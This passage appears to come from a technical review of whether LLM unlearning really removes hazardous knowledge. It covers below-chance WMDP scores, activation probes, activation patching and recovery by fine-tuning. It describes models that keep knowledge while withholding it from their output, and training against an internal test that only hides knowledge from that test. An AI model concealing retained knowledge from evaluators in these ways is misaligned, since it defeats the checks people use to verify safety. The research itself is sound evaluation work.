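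The fourth model can pass every fluency check. The clearest example is the first TAR checkpoint, whose score nearly doubled in a chat format. A new prompt is the best first check because it leaves the model unchanged.

A model can also fit more than one description. Pan and Wang's GradDiff version of Llama had collapsed on all kinds of four-choice questions but still retained some of the answers.

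### Scores well below 25%

ELM's 24% on Bio and SSPU's 23.9% on Cyber are within the sampling error of 25%, so both are compatible with guessing. Scores below that range need an explanation other than better forgetting.

One possibility is that the model knows some of the answers and steers away from them. Suppose it recognizes the correct option on a share m of the questions and always rejects it, then guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is:

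a = (1 − m) × 25%

HGU scored 14.2% on MMLU economics, which gives m = 43%. If this account is right, the model still recognized the correct answer on 43% of the questions. It might be safe in ordinary use, but someone who knew that it avoided correct answers could rule out whichever answer it chose.

A score can also fall below 25% without hidden knowledge, for example if missing answers count as wrong or the model favors a letter that is seldom correct on that test. A preference for short options would also lower the score on Bio, where the longest option is correct 46% of the time. A model that never chose the longest option and guessed among the other three would score about 18%, even with no knowledge of virology.

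Rotating the answer options shows whether the model favors a particular letter, and comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected options shows whether it favors answers of a certain length. If neither explains the score, the next step is to look for the knowledge inside the model.

### Reading the activations

A model's activations can carry information that never reaches its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves this from how the final matrix turns an activation into logits. Suppose changing the activation in some direction adds the same amount to every logit. The output probabilities then stay the same, so information encoded along that direction doesn't affect the model's text. The proof shows that hidden knowledge is possible, but finding out whether unlearned models contain it requires experiments.

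Li and colleagues' linear classifiers scored near chance. This is reasonable evidence against only the simplest kind of hiding, in which each layer still plainly represents the letter of the correct answer.

Dingeto's method adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a question with its options, and record the activation at the last token of each option.
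2. On questions the model knows, subtract the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct one. The average of these differences is the "recognition direction".
3. On a new question, find the option whose activation extends furthest along that direction.

This method identified the correct answer 85% to 93% of the time in three models that knew the answers but withheld them because of other training. When a model had never known the answers, the rate was around 30% to 40%, still above the 25% expected from chance. Clues in the options may be part of the reason.

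On Gemma-2-9b, RMU reduced recognition from 85% to 39%, which is within the margin of error of the 35% for questions the model hadn't known to begin with. On Zephyr-7B, recognition fell from 91% to 46% with RMU and to 51% with NPO, so some probably survived. In a run that unlearned only cybersecurity, biology recognition also fell, from 91% to 68%.

Dingeto concludes that the method distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot. For RMU, this conclusion holds only for the prompts and activations tested. Because RMU scrambles activations at an early layer, the recognition test would find nothing even if the later layers still stored every fact. Dingeto accepts that further training can restore some of the knowledge, and defines knowledge as erased when prompts, passwords and triggers fail to recover it.

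Reisizadeh and colleagues got a different result on Zephyr-7B. For each layer, they trained a new output matrix to write answers to WMDP-Bio questions from that layer's activations. They trained it on 80% of the questions, then had a language model grade its answers to the other 20%. In models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, almost none of the tested knowledge showed up in the normal output, but the new matrices recovered a substantial amount of it from the inner layers. More knowledge was recoverable from the RMU model than from the NPO or SimNPO models, although its multiple-choice score was about ten points lower than theirs.

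The weakness of this experiment is the size of its probe. Each activation has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the new matrix has around 131 million adjustable numbers, and it was trained on about 1,000 correct answers. It could have learned what WMDP answers usually look like and received partial credit from the grader for producing similar text. A convincing control would train the same matrix on a model that had never learned the material, but the WMDP experiment doesn't include one. This objection applies much less to Dingeto's probe, which uses a single direction that ten known questions were enough to find.

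On TOFU, researchers can set a proper zero point because a model trained without the forgotten authors exists. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copied an unlearned model's activations into the original model and checked whether the original could still produce the answer. They scored the result against the same test run with activations from the model that had never seen the authors.

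In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated the middle-layer activations of 398 unlearned models into words and checked whether the forgotten names were among the top ten. They used only prompts on which the model didn't produce the name. On a scale where 0 is the level of a model never trained on the invented authors and 1 is the level before unlearning, the median was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. This agrees with Reisizadeh and colleagues that RMU can hide more knowledge than NPO, but knowledge of invented authors differs from knowledge of virology, so the result doesn't settle the question for WMDP.

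Song and colleagues also trained models to lower this internal score directly. The score fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge after further training, so the direct training had hidden the knowledge from the test. A low score on an internal test is therefore much weaker evidence of forgetting once a developer has trained against that test.

### Recovery by further training, and the objection to it

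Several groups have found that light further training often restores much of an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP. Che and colleagues restored accuracy after every unlearning method they tested. When accuracy returns after training on text that contains none of the hazardous facts, the model probably had them all along. Results from models pretrained without hazardous text support this, because those models' hazardous knowledge stayed low even after long training on such text.

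*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* replies that tests that train an unlearned model further can teach it the answers. Its main experiment used Phi-1.5, which Microsoft released before the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark were created. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about those authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions outside the training set. Phi-1.5's original training could not have covered these authors, so the improvement must have come from patterns that the questions share. An unlearned model could improve on WMDP in the same way after training on other biology questions.

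The paper also found that models relearned from fewer examples when the new text had the same form as the text used for unlearning. After fine-tuning, letter scores on WMDP-Bio returned to roughly the base model's level. Scores based on the probability of the full answer text did not recover in the same way, especially for NPO. Some of the recovery in letter scores may therefore come from a restored ability to handle four-choice questions.

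This objection is strong against tests that train the model on benchmark questions or closely related biology. It is much weaker against tests that train on unrelated text, which might repair the model's handling of the test format but can't teach it virology. Recovery is most convincing when the model writes the correct facts after training on text that doesn't contain them.

Song and colleagues used a control to address the objection. They gave the same further training to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, and counted only how much more the unlearned model recovered. Doing this on WMDP would require a model of the same design that had never seen the hazardous text. The filtered models could serve as controls for methods applied to their unfiltered counterpart, but Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which most published scores use, have no filtered version.
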